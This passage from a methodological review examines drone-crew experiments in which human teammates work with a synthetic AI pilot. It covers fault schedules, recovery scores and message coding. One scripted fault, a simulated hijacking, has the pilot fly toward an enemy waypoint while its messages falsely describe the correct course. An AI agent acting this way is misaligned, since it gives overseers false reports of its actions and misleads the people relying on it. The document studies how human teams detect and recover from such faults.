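| Anticipation error | The pilot's judgement of when to leave | The drone turns away before the photographer has a good picture | 420 | Notice, and send the pilot back |
| Hybrid failure | The pilot's speed and altitude display, and its judgement of when to leave | The pilot lacks the figures and also leaves too early | 420 | Send the figures, and send the pilot back |
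| Simulated hijacking | Control of the pilot | The drone heads for an enemy waypoint while the pilot's messages describe the correct course | 600 | Report it to "Intel", a message channel that an experimenter answers |

In the 30-team experiment, the crew also had to get a good photograph of the target each time, even after the hijacking. In the 22-team experiment, according to McNeese and colleagues, a crew overcame the hijacking by reporting it, and the mission would then be aborted.

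Most of the faults begin abruptly, but the display power failure spreads. In *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, Grimm, Gorman and colleagues (2023) explain that the pilot, navigator and photographer lose their shared flight information in that order, then lose the screens for their own jobs in the same order. The screens come back in reverse order. The chat keeps working. Because the photographer's camera screen is the last to go, a crew that passes on the settings quickly enough can still take the picture.

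### Seven minutes with each kind of fault

In these two examples the faults and remedies are real, but the waypoint, the settings and the timing of the crew's actions are invented.

The message cut begins as the drone approaches a target called DOCK. In the first minute, the photographer asks the pilot to climb to 2,700 feet and gets an error message. A second attempt also fails. The pilot's own messages still reach the photographer, and the pilot has no sign that anything is wrong. In the third minute, the photographer asks the navigator to pass the request on. The navigator doesn't normally handle camera requests, but retypes it for the pilot. By the fifth minute, the drone is at 2,700 feet and the photographer has a good picture. The photographer has to tell the pilot about the picture through the navigator too.

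Repeating the request would only have produced more error messages, but the pilot could understand it once it arrived by another route.

Suppose the fault at DOCK is comprehension error II. The photographer asks for 2,700 feet, and the drone settles at 2,100. The photographer and the navigator can both see the altitude on their own screens, so either could notice the error. The photographer waits a minute in case the pilot is still adjusting, then repeats the request and names the target, but the altitude doesn't change. In the fourth minute, the navigator resends the altitude limits, which doesn't work either. In the fifth minute, the photographer makes the request a third time. The drone climbs, and the crew gets the picture with one minute left.

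Rerouting didn't help this crew, because both routes led to the same faulty pilot. A crew that gave up after the second attempt would have failed. But skill only partly explains this crew's success. Even a perfectly clear first message fails, so when the pilot understands depends partly on the hidden experimenter's script.

Johnson and colleagues drew this contrast between rerouting and persistence from the three most effective and three least effective crews in the 22-team experiment. Six crews, chosen after the results were known, are weak evidence for a general rule. The contrast is more convincing as a description of how these particular faults work.

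### Faults that fit neither category neatly

The two categories describe what the experimenters did, which may differ from what the crew experiences. During a pilot data failure, the experimenters blank part of the pilot's screen. The participants can't see that screen and only know that the pilot is asking for figures, which also happens in comprehension error I. In the first case the pilot wants the drone's current state, and in the second the pilot wants details of the target that the crew has already sent. A busy navigator could easily miss this difference, and typing out the figures is a sensible response to both.

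The hybrid failure belongs to both categories by design, and Johnson and colleagues left it out of their comparison of the two. The hijacking is harder to classify. Johnson and colleagues count it as an autonomy failure, presumably because the pilot's actions and messages are wrong, but McNeese and colleagues and Grimm and colleagues treat cyberattacks as a third category. There is a good case for a third category, because the crew needs to respond differently. A pilot that misunderstands a message is still operating toward the crew's goals, so the crew can correct it by explaining again. Persistence of this kind is the supposed remedy for autonomy failures, but it would be the wrong response to a hijacked pilot, which is under an attacker's control. The crew has to stop trusting that pilot and alert someone outside the team.

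Whether the hijacking counts as an autonomy failure affects the results. Each crew in the 30-team experiment faced three autonomy failures if it is included, so excluding it removes a third of the evidence on them. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the line between automation and autonomy failures was clear in their study because they designed it that way, and that it may not be as clear elsewhere.

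### Two schedules

The 22-team experiment had 44 participants, 21 men and 23 women aged 18 to 36, from Arizona State University and the surrounding area. After half an hour of slides and half an hour of hands-on practice, each crew flew four missions in a first session of about six hours, including breaks. The crew returned one or two weeks later for six more missions, which took about seven hours. Every crew faced every type of failure, so the researchers compared each crew's behaviour under different conditions rather than comparing separate groups.

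In the 30-team experiment, each team had five missions in one session of about seven hours. The teams were split into three groups, each with different training. This table shows when each fault occurred, according to Grimm and colleagues. The numbers in brackets are the targets at which the faults began.

| Mission | 22-team experiment | 30-team training experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
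| 2 | Photographer data (2), comprehension error I (4) | Photographer data (2), comprehension error I (4) |
| 3 | Anticipation error (2), partial pilot data (4) | Comprehension error II (1), pilot data (3) |
| 4 | Pilot data (1), comprehension error II (3) | Hybrid (2), message cut (4) |
| 5 | Pilot data (2), anticipation error (4) | Display power (2), hijacking (4) |
| 6 | Comprehension error I (2), photographer data (4) | |
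| 7 | Partial pilot data (1), anticipation error (3) | |
| 8 | Comprehension error II (1), pilot data (3) | |
| 9 | Comprehension error II (1), partial pilot data (3) | |
| 10 | Pilot data (2), comprehension error II (4), hijacking (last ten minutes) | |

In a partial pilot data failure, the pilot loses only the altitude and airspeed data. A full failure also removes the time, distance and bearing to the target.

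Each crew in the 22-team experiment faced 19 scheduled failures, or 418 across all crews. Each crew had encountered all six ordinary failure types once by the end of the fourth mission, and the second session repeated all six.

The published accounts disagree on some details. For the ninth mission of the 22-team experiment, Lematta lists a photographer data failure at the third target and an anticipation error at the fifth, and says the hijacking took up the last 20 minutes of the tenth mission, not the last ten. McNeese and colleagues give crews 400 seconds to overcome an automation failure, while Grimm and colleagues give 300 for the photographer's display and 420 for the pilot's. For the third mission of the 30-team experiment, Johnson and colleagues list the pilot data failure first, but Grimm and colleagues put the comprehension error two targets before it. These differences don't change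 the overall design, but another laboratory would have to resolve them before repeating the experiments.

### The rules behind the schedules

Both schedules start with a fault-free mission, which gives the researchers a baseline for each crew. It is a poor baseline for later missions because the crew is still learning during the first one. A second fault-free mission near the end would show how a practised, tired crew performs without faults. Grimm and colleagues partly avoid the problem by comparing the minutes during a fault with routine minutes elsewhere in the missions.

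The researchers start most faults at a particular target instead of a particular time. A fault at minute 15 might occur while one crew is negotiating over a photograph and another is flying between zones with nothing urgent to do. If the fault starts at the second target, both crews are at a similar point in their work. A slow crew may never reach the chosen target, which is probably why nearly all the faults come at one of the first four targets.

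The two ordinary faults in a mission are always two targets apart. Johnson and colleagues used pilot tests to choose the timing and duration of the faults, so that crews would be likely to meet each one without overlap. The margin is narrow, because a crew that photographs 12 targets in 40 minutes spends about 400 seconds on two of them, and most faults can last 420 seconds. If faults overlapped, nobody could tell which one a crew was responding to, or whether the crew had failed at the second because it was still busy with the first.

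Even with this spacing, two faults that run to their time limits take up 14 of the 40 minutes in the fourth mission of the 30-team experiment, and 15.5 minutes in the fifth.

Every fault also has a remedy, which is fair to the participants but excludes the many real failures in which the right decision is to abandon the task. The hijacking comes closest to such a failure, at least in the version that ends with the mission aborted.

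The participants had also been told some of the remedies. The photographer's guide that Lematta reproduces includes a sample message telling the pilot to go back to a target, which is the remedy for an anticipation error. Both guides contain sample sentences for reporting the drone's altitude, airspeed, distance and bearing, which a pilot with a blank display needs. McNeese and colleagues report that experimenters pointed out the enemy waypoint to navigators during training and told them to alert Intel if the drone moved towards it. Grimm and colleagues define resilience as a capacity to recover from conditions that were previously outside a team's competence, but some of these faults test the more modest ability to remember a briefing under time pressure and recognise that it applies.

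Finally, the faults are meant to get harder, so that crews have some experience before they face the worst ones. The 30-team schedule moves from a blank display to a combined fault, and ends with a failure of every screen and a hostile takeover. Of all the rules, this one makes the results hardest to interpret.

### What a fixed order mixes up

Every crew in the 30-team experiment met the faults in the same order. This does not harm the comparison between the three training groups, which was the experiment's main purpose, but it makes it very hard to tell which faults are difficult.

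In the 30-team experiment, each fault appears in only one mission. Crews were less likely to overcome the automation failure in the fourth mission than the one in the second, and Johnson and colleagues attribute this to the greater complexity of the later fault. They may well be right, because a photographer who must find a new route for messages has more to work out than one who must ask for some figures. But the crews had also flown two more missions by then. Practice should have improved their performance and fatigue should have reduced it, so the real difference in difficulty could be larger or smaller than the results suggest.

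Grimm and colleagues had the same problem with a different measure. They calculated the entropy, or variety, of vehicle, control and message states over two-minute windows, as a sign of how much a crew was reorganising its work. They also rated the complexity of the failures as 1 for the second and third missions, 2 for the fourth and 3 for the fifth. Entropy was highest during the comprehension errors in the second and third missions, which had the lowest complexity rating. A pilot that misunderstands may be more disruptive than a hijacked one, or crews may have learned enough by the fifth mission to respond with less trial and error. The complexity rating rises with the mission number, so the data fit both explanations.

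The 22-team schedule is better in this respect. Each mission from the second to the tenth has one ordinary automation failure and one ordinary autonomy failure, and the automation failure comes first in five of the nine. Practice and fatigue are therefore unlikely to explain why Grimm and colleagues found more entropy during autonomy failures than during automation failures in this experiment. Researchers can also compare a crew's first and second attempts at a repeated fault. These comparisons are harder to interpret, because the crew has flown four more missions and had a break of at least a week by the time the photographer's display fails again in the sixth mission.

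Lematta used the schedule to examine whether new faults lead crews to try new ways of communicating. She excluded routine messages about targets and counted messages that a crew had never sent before in the same words or to the same people. The average fell from 42.8 in the first mission to 26.1 in the eighth, then rose to 44.7 in the tenth. Lematta argues that settling into a routine, which might leave crews with fewer new things to say, cannot explain the rise in the tenth mission, when the hijacking occurred. That is a fair argument against routine as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that the novelty of the hijacking caused the rise, because the tenth mission also had more targets than the others and three faults instead of two.

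The hijacking is the hardest fault to interpret. It happens only once per crew, so Grimm and colleagues left it out of their statistical tests for the 22-team experiment. It also comes last in both experiments. A navigator who misses it may have believed the pilot's false information, but may also have been tired at the end of a seven-hour session or busy with more targets than usual.

### What a different order would cost

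Researchers usually deal with this problem by counterbalancing, which means giving different groups the same conditions in different orders. The 30-team experiment has four missions with faults. Call the pair of faults from the second mission A, and those from the third, fourth and fifth missions B, C and D. Four orders are enough to put each pair in each position once:

| | Mission 2 | Mission 3 | Mission 4 | Mission 5 |
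|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of crews | A | B | D | C |
| Second quarter | B | C | A | D |
| Third quarter | C | D | B | A |
| Last quarter | D | A | C | B |

If crews struggled with D wherever it came, D would be difficult, but if they struggled in the fifth mission whatever it contained, the cause would be the mission's position. Each pair also directly follows every other pair exactly once, which helps even out the effects of whatever the crew has just been through.

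Dividing the crews evenly among four orders would take only six more crews, because each of the three training groups would need 12 instead of 10, raising the total from 30 to 36. At two participants per crew, seven hours per session and $10 an hour, the extra crews would cost $840 in participant payments. They would also require 42 hours of laboratory time from a trained pilot and the other experimenters. But each order would have only three crews from each training group, far too few to show whether a particular kind of training helps with a particular fault at a particular stage.

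The damage to the crews' experience could be more serious. A quarter of them would meet the hijacking in their second mission, and people whose pilot has just given them false information may treat every later misunderstanding as another attack. Counterbalancing spreads this effect across the averages but does not remove it. It also would not separate practice from fatigue, since both build up with every mission. To separate them, the researchers would need to give some crews longer rests or include a group that met no faults until the end.

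A compromise that requires no extra crews would be to leave the hijacking at the end, where it can't affect the other results, and have half of each training group meet the other faults in reverse order. This would cancel out any steady improvement or decline across those faults, though not a sudden one. Grimm and colleagues suggest that a simpler, more tightly controlled experiment with fewer types of failure might help clarify their results.

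### Single faults and error rates

Experimenters can make a machine unreliable by scheduling its faults, or by setting how often it goes wrong and letting the errors occur at random. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) defines a system's accuracy in the second way, as the probability of an acceptable response to an input drawn from a given range of cases.

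Suppose the pilot had a 10 per cent chance of misunderstanding the crew at each of 12 targets. Crews would meet an average of 1.2 errors per mission, but about 28 per cent would meet none and about 11 per cent would meet three or more. Those differences would obscure a comparison between small groups of crews. Scheduling the errors avoids this problem. Researchers who study whether people rely on a machine to the right degree instead need many decisions, most of them correct, so that participants can form an impression of how reliable the machine is and act on it. Eight dramatic faults in five missions provide little evidence about that kind of reliance.

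An error rate also omits properties that Larwood and colleagues consider separately: whether a system's unacceptable responses have a persistent structure, whether it gives the same response to the same input, and whether small changes in the input produce large changes in the output. Two pilots could each be wrong a tenth of the time, one at random and the other whenever a message contained shorthand. A crew could learn to prevent the second pilot's errors. Crews in the drone experiments can't do this, because the comprehension errors occur on schedule however carefully the navigator writes. The experiments therefore test how people recover from a machine's mistakes, but not how they learn to avoid them.

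Unplanned failures would let researchers study both if there were enough of them. *Evaluating sociotechnical dynamics in a simulated remotely-piloted aircraft system* (2019) examines unplanned autonomy failures, but it has only four.

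## How is a team's recovery scored, and how often do teams recover?

The Arizona State researchers score each drone crew in four ways: over the whole mission, at each target, for each fault, and on the quality of its teamwork. They use separate scores because a crew can photograph many targets but recover from few faults, or deal with every fault but have a slow mission.

### Missions and targets

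The *mission score* depends on alarms, missed targets and the rate of good photographs. The photograph rate carries the most weight, according to McNeese and colleagues. Published descriptions of the score differ in detail. Grimm and colleagues include fuel and battery use, and Lematta counts priority targets separately.

This score shows whether a crew did its job, but it is a poor measure of recovery. A mission usually contains two faults and at least nine ordinary targets, so a crew with a low score may have handled both faults well and lost points elsewhere.

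Target processing efficiency comes closer to the fault, because the researchers calculate it separately for each target. These invented cases apply its deductions of one point per second inside the radius and 200 points for a missed photograph:

| What the crew does | Seconds inside the radius | Photograph | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works smoothly | 90 | Good | 910 |
| Struggles and fails | 150 | Missed | 650 |
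| Gives up after a minute | 60 | Missed | 740 |
| Keeps trying for five minutes | 300 | Good | 700 |

A crew that gives up after a minute can score higher than one that keeps trying and gets the photograph, because a missed photograph lowers the score only as much as 200 seconds at the target, and most faults can last 420 seconds. When the pilot misunderstands a message, the remedy is to keep repeating it, so a crew can lose points by doing what the researchers hope to see. The score also leaves out time spent outside the target's radius, so a crew that resolves a fault on the way to the target loses no points. This seems fair, but the score won't show that the crew had any trouble.

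### Recoveries and teamwork

A crew's recovery score for each fault is 1 if it overcomes the fault and 0 if it doesn't. This depends on the photograph for most faults, but on the report to Intel for the hijacking in the 22-team experiment. The researchers add up these scores to get each crew's total.

They also use the total to measure *team situation awareness*, meaning how well the members notice a change in their circumstances and respond to it together. They reason that a team shows its awareness by acting on it. But a team that recovers after one minute gets the same score as a team that needs nearly seven.

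The fourth score is the *process rating*. Two experimenters separately rate the crew's teamwork at each target from 0 to 4, using a guide that Lematta reproduces. A crew gets 0 if it meets a problem and moves on without trying to solve it. It gets 2 if it does the job but nobody confirms receiving information. According to the guide, skipping confirmation usually works well until a fault occurs. A crew gets 4 if its members acknowledge what they hear and agree on what to do at later targets.

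The rating is useful because it measures teamwork separately from results. According to the guide, a crew with poor teamwork can "accidentally produce a high score", and a crew can do everything right and still fail for reasons such as weak knowledge or lack of skill.

However, the guide fits the failure experiments badly. The experimenters rate only a crew's first visit to a target, after the drone has left. If the pilot leaves too early and the crew sends it back, the successful second visit doesn't count. Crews also get credit for acknowledgement under the guide, but Lematta notes that the machine pilot doesn't confirm that it has understood. A crew may therefore get a lower rating because of how the researchers designed its pilot.

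### Recovery rates in the 22-team experiment

McNeese and colleagues report that crews overcame 65 per cent of automation failures, 64 per cent of autonomy failures and 41 per cent of hijackings. Each crew faced nine automation failures and nine autonomy failures, or 198 of each in total, so the one-point difference between the first two rates is about two failures.

The hijacking figure is based on nine of the 22 crews. With so few crews, the true rate for similar people could plausibly be from about 23 to 61 per cent. The hijacking was probably harder to overcome than the other faults, but the experiment can't show by how much.

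McNeese and colleagues do not report how often the same crews photographed ordinary targets. If crews missed one ordinary target in ten, some of their failed recoveries would have been misses even without a fault.

Crews recovered from automation and autonomy failures nearly equally often, but their speed differed. *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams* (Demir, McNeese and colleagues, 2019) used message times from the same experiment to estimate how long crews took to devise a new way of working and to put it into practice. By these measures, crews coped better with automation failures, and they also made better progress through the targets.

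### Why recoveries rose for one kind of failure and fell for the other

As the missions went on, crews overcame more automation failures but fewer autonomy failures, according to the laboratory's summary of the experiment. Their mission scores, target processing efficiency and process ratings all rose over the same period, so they were not getting worse at the task in general. Tiredness alone can't explain why they overcame fewer autonomy failures, since it should have affected recovery from both kinds.

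Harder faults are a likely cause. The researchers consider the second comprehension error, in which the drone flies at the wrong speed and altitude, the most complex of the three ordinary autonomy failures. It occurs only once between the second and seventh missions, then in either two or all three of the last three missions (the published schedules disagree). The different automation failures are spread more evenly and have nearly the same remedy, so crews had plenty of chances to practise it.

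Falling trust may also have contributed. Trust in the pilot declined between the first and second sessions, and people who expect the pilot to misunderstand may stop repeating themselves too soon. But failed recoveries could just as easily have caused the decline in trust.

Demir and colleagues suggest almost the opposite, that people may have trusted the pilot too much, doubted themselves and let the fault continue. They also point out that automation failures are more obvious, because somebody usually starts asking for the missing information, while a pilot's odd behaviour takes longer to recognise. Both ideas plausibly explain why autonomy failures are harder to handle, but not why crews would overcome fewer of them with practice.

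Comparing the same fault at different times would help decide between these explanations. Crews faced the second comprehension error in the fourth mission and again in the eighth. If they did equally well both times, the changing mix of faults would be the best explanation for the decline. If they did worse the second time, falling trust would become a more plausible explanation.

### High, medium and low performers

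McNeese and colleagues wanted to know whether more successful crews trusted the pilot more, so they grouped the crews using *k-means clustering*. The method treats each crew's average mission score, average target processing efficiency and number of faults overcome as a position in three-dimensional space. It starts with a chosen number of group centres, assigns each crew to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its crews, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

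The researchers had to choose how many groups to make. More groups always fit the data more tightly, so they looked for the point where adding another stopped helping much. The fit improved sharply with a second group and more modestly with a third, then levelled off. They chose three, though two would also have been defensible.

Lematta gives the average scores for the groups in her analysis:

| | Low | Medium | High |
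|---|---|---|---|
| Mission score | 275 | 303 | 381 |
| Target processing efficiency | 829 | 898 | 904 |
| Faults overcome per mission | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

If the last row covers the nine missions with faults, the low, medium and high groups overcame about 54, 68 and 85 per cent of their faults. This large difference isn't evidence that good crews recover more often, because the crews were grouped partly by their number of recoveries.

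The medium crews were nearly as efficient at each target as the high crews, but their mission scores were much closer to those of the low crews. Lematta suggests that keeping up this efficiency somewhat hurt the medium crews' performance on the mission as a whole.

The number of recoveries may have had very little influence on the grouping. The low and high groups differ by 106 points in mission score and 75 points in efficiency, but only by about six recoveries over the whole experiment. K-means uses squared distances, so if the researchers used the raw numbers, recoveries would account for about 0.2 per cent of the squared distance between those two groups. Analysts usually prevent this by putting all measures on a common scale first, but McNeese and colleagues don't mention doing so.

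### Which crews were in which group?

The published accounts also differ on how many crews the groups contained. McNeese and colleagues left out two crews because they had high performance scores but overcame few faults. Lematta also reports two crews missing from the clustering, but attributes one exclusion to a measurement error and the other to extremely low performance. She then dropped a third crew because some of its messages were missing. A later analysis of the crews' messages reports using the groups from McNeese and colleagues, but its groups include all 22 crews.

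McNeese and colleagues don't state the size of each group. Standard errors shrink as a group gets larger, though, and those in their trust results fit groups of four, ten and six.

| Account | Low | Medium | High | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McNeese and colleagues, inferred from standard errors | 4 | 10 | 6 | 20 |
| Lematta | 7 | 7 | 5 | 19 |
| Later analysis of messages | 7 | 7 | 8 | 22 |

Leaving out or restoring a few crews cannot explain all of this. The low group grew from four crews to seven between the first account and Lematta's, even though Lematta had one crew fewer, so at least three crews must have changed groups. This may have happened because k-means can produce different groups from different starting points. Results about "low-performing teams" in different papers may therefore describe different crews.

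If McNeese and colleagues are right, the two crews they excluded did well at the task but recovered badly from faults. Those crews are evidence that a team can be good at one without being good at the other, so excluding them makes performance and recovery look more closely linked than they were. If the later analysis put them back, they probably joined the high group, which would then include two crews that were poor at recovering.

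### Understanding or luck?

A crew can score 1 for a recovery without understanding the fault. Suppose the pilot's display fails and the pilot asks for the drone's altitude. The photographer reads the figure off the screen, sends it and gets a good picture, perhaps without ever realising that anything was broken. During a comprehension error, a crew may likewise answer the same question four times out of politeness, until the script allows the pilot to understand.

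A crew can also correctly identify a problem and still score 0, the same as a crew that noticed nothing. For example, the navigator might realize that the pilot has misunderstood the altitude and resend it, but the photographer might then choose the wrong shutter speed and run out of time.

The laboratory already had a more detailed measure, *Coordinated Awareness of Situation in Teams*, which Lematta describes. For each fault, researchers record the messages in which members tell one another about the problem, the messages in which they coordinate a response, and whether they overcome the fault. The photographer who only answered the pilot's question would get credit for the response and the outcome, but not for recognising the fault. The navigator whose crew ran out of time would get credit for recognising the fault and responding to it. This measure is much closer to what "awareness" normally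 means, but researchers can credit only what people type, so someone who silently works out the problem and fixes it could appear to have been lucky.

Other scores focus on the size of the setback. Grimm (2020), in *Dynamical Analysis and Modeling of Team Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, used a *ground truth resilience score*, the crew's efficiency at the target after the fault minus its efficiency at the target with the fault. In one example from Grimm and colleagues' later, more detailed explanation, a crew's efficiency was 622 during an autonomy failure and 935 at the next target, so its resilience score was 313. Another crew's efficiency went from 938 to 974, for a resilience score of only 36, because the fault had hardly affected the crew.

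A low resilience score can therefore describe an excellent crew or a hopeless one, since a crew that scores 600 at both targets gets 0. Grimm and colleagues deal with this by also looking at whether efficiency was high or low at each target. They classified crews from the 22-team and 30-team experiments by their most common pattern:

| At the target with the fault | At the next target | Number of crews |
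|---|---|---|
| High | High | 29 |
| High | Low | 0 |
| Low | High | 9 |
| Low | Low | 19 |

On these figures, crews that did well under a fault had usually avoided a setback, and recovering from one was much less common. The counts add up to 57, but the two experiments had only 52 crews. The researchers may have counted some crews twice because those crews showed two patterns equally often, but they don't say so.

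Grimm and colleagues also argue that most low resilience scores came from crews that handled the fault well, rather than crews that did badly throughout. They cite a correlation of −0.63 between efficiency at the faulty target and the resilience score for autonomy failures in the 22-team experiment. This is weak support because they calculate the resilience score by subtracting that same efficiency, which tends to produce a negative correlation by itself. If crews' results at the two targets were unrelated and equally variable, the correlation would be about −0.71.

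Researchers can also time how quickly a crew's pattern of activity changes after a fault and then settles. Yin, Grimm and colleagues (2025), in *Observing resilient performance in space-based teaming mission using digital technologies*, applied this to a simulated space mission, and shorter times distinguished the more resilient team in two engineering tests. Unlike the yes-or-no score, timing can separate a quick recovery from a slow one, but a crew may quickly change what it is doing without knowing what went wrong.

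## What do the team's messages reveal?

A recovery score of 1 or 0 shows whether a crew got its photograph, and the chat log can help show how. Some researchers classify each message by its purpose, such as giving a teammate a fact or asking for one. Others ignore the words and look for patterns in who types when.

### Coding messages as pushes and pulls

*Pushing* means sending a teammate information unasked, and *pulling* means asking a teammate for it. A navigator who sends the altitude limits before the pilot needs them is pushing. A pilot who has to ask for them is pulling. Earlier research on all-human teams found that the better teams pushed more, especially when they were busy.

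Two experimenters independently coded the messages from the 22-team experiment. Five of their codes count as pushes or pulls. The examples come from the coding guide that Lematta reproduces.

| Code | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Status update | Push | The pilot tells the photographer, "I am at 2500 feet now" |
| Suggestion | Push | The navigator tells the pilot to speed up between targets and slow down on arrival |
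| Planning ahead | Push | The pilot asks the navigator, "Where are we going after LVN?" |
| Inquiry about others' status | Pull | The navigator asks the pilot about the heading or the fuel |
| Repeated request | Pull | The photographer keeps asking for information needed for a photograph |

Cohen's kappa, which measures the coders' agreement beyond what chance would produce, was about 0.84 for pushes and 0.86 for pulls, where 1 is perfect agreement. If the coders would agree on half the messages by chance, a kappa of 0.84 means they agreed on 92 per cent. This is high, but it shows only that two people applied the guide in the same way.

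The guide doesn't clearly separate offering information from asking for it. It counts planning ahead as a push, but its example of planning ahead is a question. It defines a status update as any message that informs others of the current status, so an answer to a question could count as a push even though somebody asked for it. Repeated requests can be for actions as well as information. When the pilot misunderstands an altitude and the photographer asks for 2,700 feet again, a coder could reasonably call the message a pull, although the photographer is resending information.

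The pilot's scripted messages also count as team messages. In the first comprehension error, each repetition of the pilot's question fits the definition of a pull. Some of the behaviour attributed to the crew during a fault is therefore scripted as part of that fault.

### Crews ask more as well as tell more

The researchers divided each crew's pushes and pulls by the minutes it spent in each situation, because a crew spends far more time on routine work than on faults. They then compared the high, medium and low performers, grouped by mission score, target processing efficiency and faults overcome. The last column of this table shows the average push rate divided by the average pull rate.

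| Crews | Situation | Pushes per minute | Pulls per minute | Pushes per pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | No failure | 1.18 | 0.81 | 1.46 |
| High | Automation failure | 1.59 | 1.22 | 1.30 |
| High | Autonomy failure | 2.04 | 1.63 | 1.25 |
| Medium | No failure | 1.12 | 0.68 | 1.65 |
| Medium | Automation failure | 1.43 | 1.04 | 1.38 |
| Medium | Autonomy failure | 1.57 | 1.26 | 1.25 |
| Low | No failure | 0.94 | 0.85 | 1.11 |
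| Low | Automation failure | 1.42 | 1.35 | 1.05 |
| Low | Autonomy failure | 1.50 | 1.39 | 1.08 |

All three groups pushed and pulled more often during faults. The high performers did both even more often when the fault was in the pilot instead of the equipment, while the low performers' rates were about the same for both kinds of fault. Over a full seven-minute autonomy failure, the high performers' rates come to about 14 pushes and 11 pulls, and the low performers' to about 10 of each.

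The high-performing crews asked twice as many questions per minute during autonomy failures as in routine work. The researchers had expected these crews to volunteer information instead of asking questions as faults became more complex. The increase seems sensible, because a crew can anticipate what a teammate needs during a familiar sequence of work, but someone who doesn't know why the drone is at the wrong altitude has to ask.

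This makes the *anticipation ratio* harder to interpret. Johnson and colleagues later used this ratio, the number of pushes divided by the number of pulls, to compare kinds of training. A high ratio is supposed to show that teammates anticipate one another's needs. Yet the high performers' ratio fell from about 1.46 in routine work to 1.25 in autonomy failures, even though they were sending more information. They added 0.86 pushes and 0.82 pulls per minute, and adding nearly equal amounts to both numbers in a ratio moves it towards 1.

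The ratio also ranks the groups wrongly. In routine work the medium performers had the highest ratio, because they asked the fewest questions. A crew can get a high ratio by volunteering a lot of information or by failing to ask for what it needs, so a change in the ratio means little without the two rates behind it. (These are ratios of group averages, and the average of each crew's own ratio could be somewhat different.)

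The evidence for differences between the groups is weaker than the table may suggest. In the analysis, push rates rose by different amounts in different groups, but the groups' overall push rates did not differ significantly. In automation failures, the low and medium performers pushed almost equally often. The statistical test also had about 545 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information it assumed, although there were only 22 crews. If some crews habitually respond to faults with many messages, their repeated missions are not independent, and the test overstates the certainty of the result.

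Totals for a whole crew also don't show who is informing whom. Another of the laboratory's studies, of pairs of teammates, found that under degraded conditions anticipatory pushing rose between the two humans but fell between the humans and the pilot. A crew could therefore push more information overall while telling its faulty member less.

### When the remedy is a message

Successful crews sent more information during faults, but it is hard to learn much from this because sending information is how a crew overcomes most faults. Any crew that recovers from such a fault will have made extra pushes, and often extra pulls.

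The researchers acknowledge the overlap but argue that crews could in theory have overcome every fault by either pushing or pulling information. That is plausible for a blank display, since the person who lacks the figures can ask for them or a teammate can volunteer them. It is less plausible for a comprehension error, because the remedy the researchers list is for the crew to provide the information again.

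In the fourth and eighth missions, the second comprehension error made the pilot fly at the wrong speed or altitude, and pushing peaked while pulling dipped. The researchers suggest that the most severe faults forced crews to communicate more efficiently. But pushing can also rise when communication is inefficient. A crew that resends the altitude four times because the script prevents the pilot from understanding it produces four pushes.

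The performance groups add a second circularity, because the researchers formed them partly by counting the faults each crew overcame, then asked how the groups behaved during those faults. This may matter less than it appears to, since the count barely affected the grouping if the researchers used the raw scores. But crews also raised their other two scores by taking good photographs, including at faulty targets, so some circularity would remain.

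Another problem is that dividing by time gives faster crews a higher rate for the same number of messages. If every crew needs eight pushes to get through a certain fault, a crew that takes four minutes has a rate of 2.0 per minute, and one that takes five and a half minutes has a rate of about 1.5. That difference is close to the actual gap between the high and low performers in autonomy failures. The high performers may have sent the same number of messages in less time, in which case the rate mainly measures their speed.

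To check whether the high performers simply typed more, the researchers repeated the analysis with the total number of messages. The groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.80), and the researchers concluded that their findings were specific to pushing and pulling. This result makes general talkativeness an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't resolve the main circularity, which is that crews fix a fault by sending a particular kind of message. The check also doesn't account for speed, because the researchers describe the measure as a number of messages, not a rate. Crews that send the same number of messages in different amounts of time will have different rates.

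The routine periods provide cleaner evidence because no fault is affecting what people type. In those periods, the high performers pushed 1.18 times a minute and the low performers 0.94, a difference of about one message every four minutes. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams* (Demir, 2019) also reports that crews in the ACT-R experiment who pushed more information tended to perform better and overcome more obstacles. Crews with the software pilot pulled more than they pushed, while crews with human pilots did the reverse. The pilots in that experiment differed greatly in skill, so a good pilot could have improved both the messages and the results.

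A better test would use each crew's push rate in the first mission, which had no faults, to predict its later recoveries. Researchers already have the data to do this, and a crew's response to a fault could not affect the prediction.

### Do better crews try new messages?

Lematta also asked whether successful crews experiment more with how they communicate. Repeating a routine may be efficient until something unfamiliar happens, when a crew that has tried other messages and recipients may know what else works. For example, the navigator might start copying the photographer in on waypoint details and find that the photographer then negotiates with the pilot earlier.

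She expected the high performers to explore the most, which she measured by counting new, non-routine messages. The high performers averaged 45.6 such messages per mission, compared with 22.5 for the medium performers and 36.5 for the low performers.

Only the difference between the high and medium performers was statistically significant, and only because Lematta accepted a 10 per cent risk of a false positive instead of the usual 5. She chose this threshold because she had just 19 crews and an untested measure. The overall difference between the groups was not quite significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.053).

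The low performers' result doesn't fit well with the idea that exploration helps. Lematta suggests that they may have explored at bad moments or in unhelpful ways, such as sending unnecessary details while the crew was trying to take a photograph. This is possible, but the number of new messages can't test it, because all new messages are counted the same way. "Go back to H-area", sent for the first time, is a new message, and so is a complaint, a joke or an old sentence with a new spelling mistake. A confused crew will send many new messages without deliberately exploring anything.

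The medium performers look more consistent across the two analyses. They asked the fewest questions in routine work, sent the fewest new messages, and were nearly as efficient at their targets as the high performers. They may have found an efficient routine and kept to it. However, the two analyses did not use exactly the same crews, and the group memberships may differ.

### Patterns in who types when

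Coding messages takes a long time and depends on judgement. *Joint recurrence quantification analysis* needs only the time and sender of each message, and it measures how much a crew's communication pattern repeats.

The researchers divide a mission into one-minute windows. Each crew member gets a 1 for any minute in which they sent at least one message and a 0 for any other minute. Here are six invented minutes:

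| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pilot | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Photographer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The next step is to compare every minute with every later minute and record a *recurrence* when each of the three members is in the same state in both minutes. There are four recurrences, between minutes 1 and 4, 1 and 6, 4 and 6, and 2 and 5.

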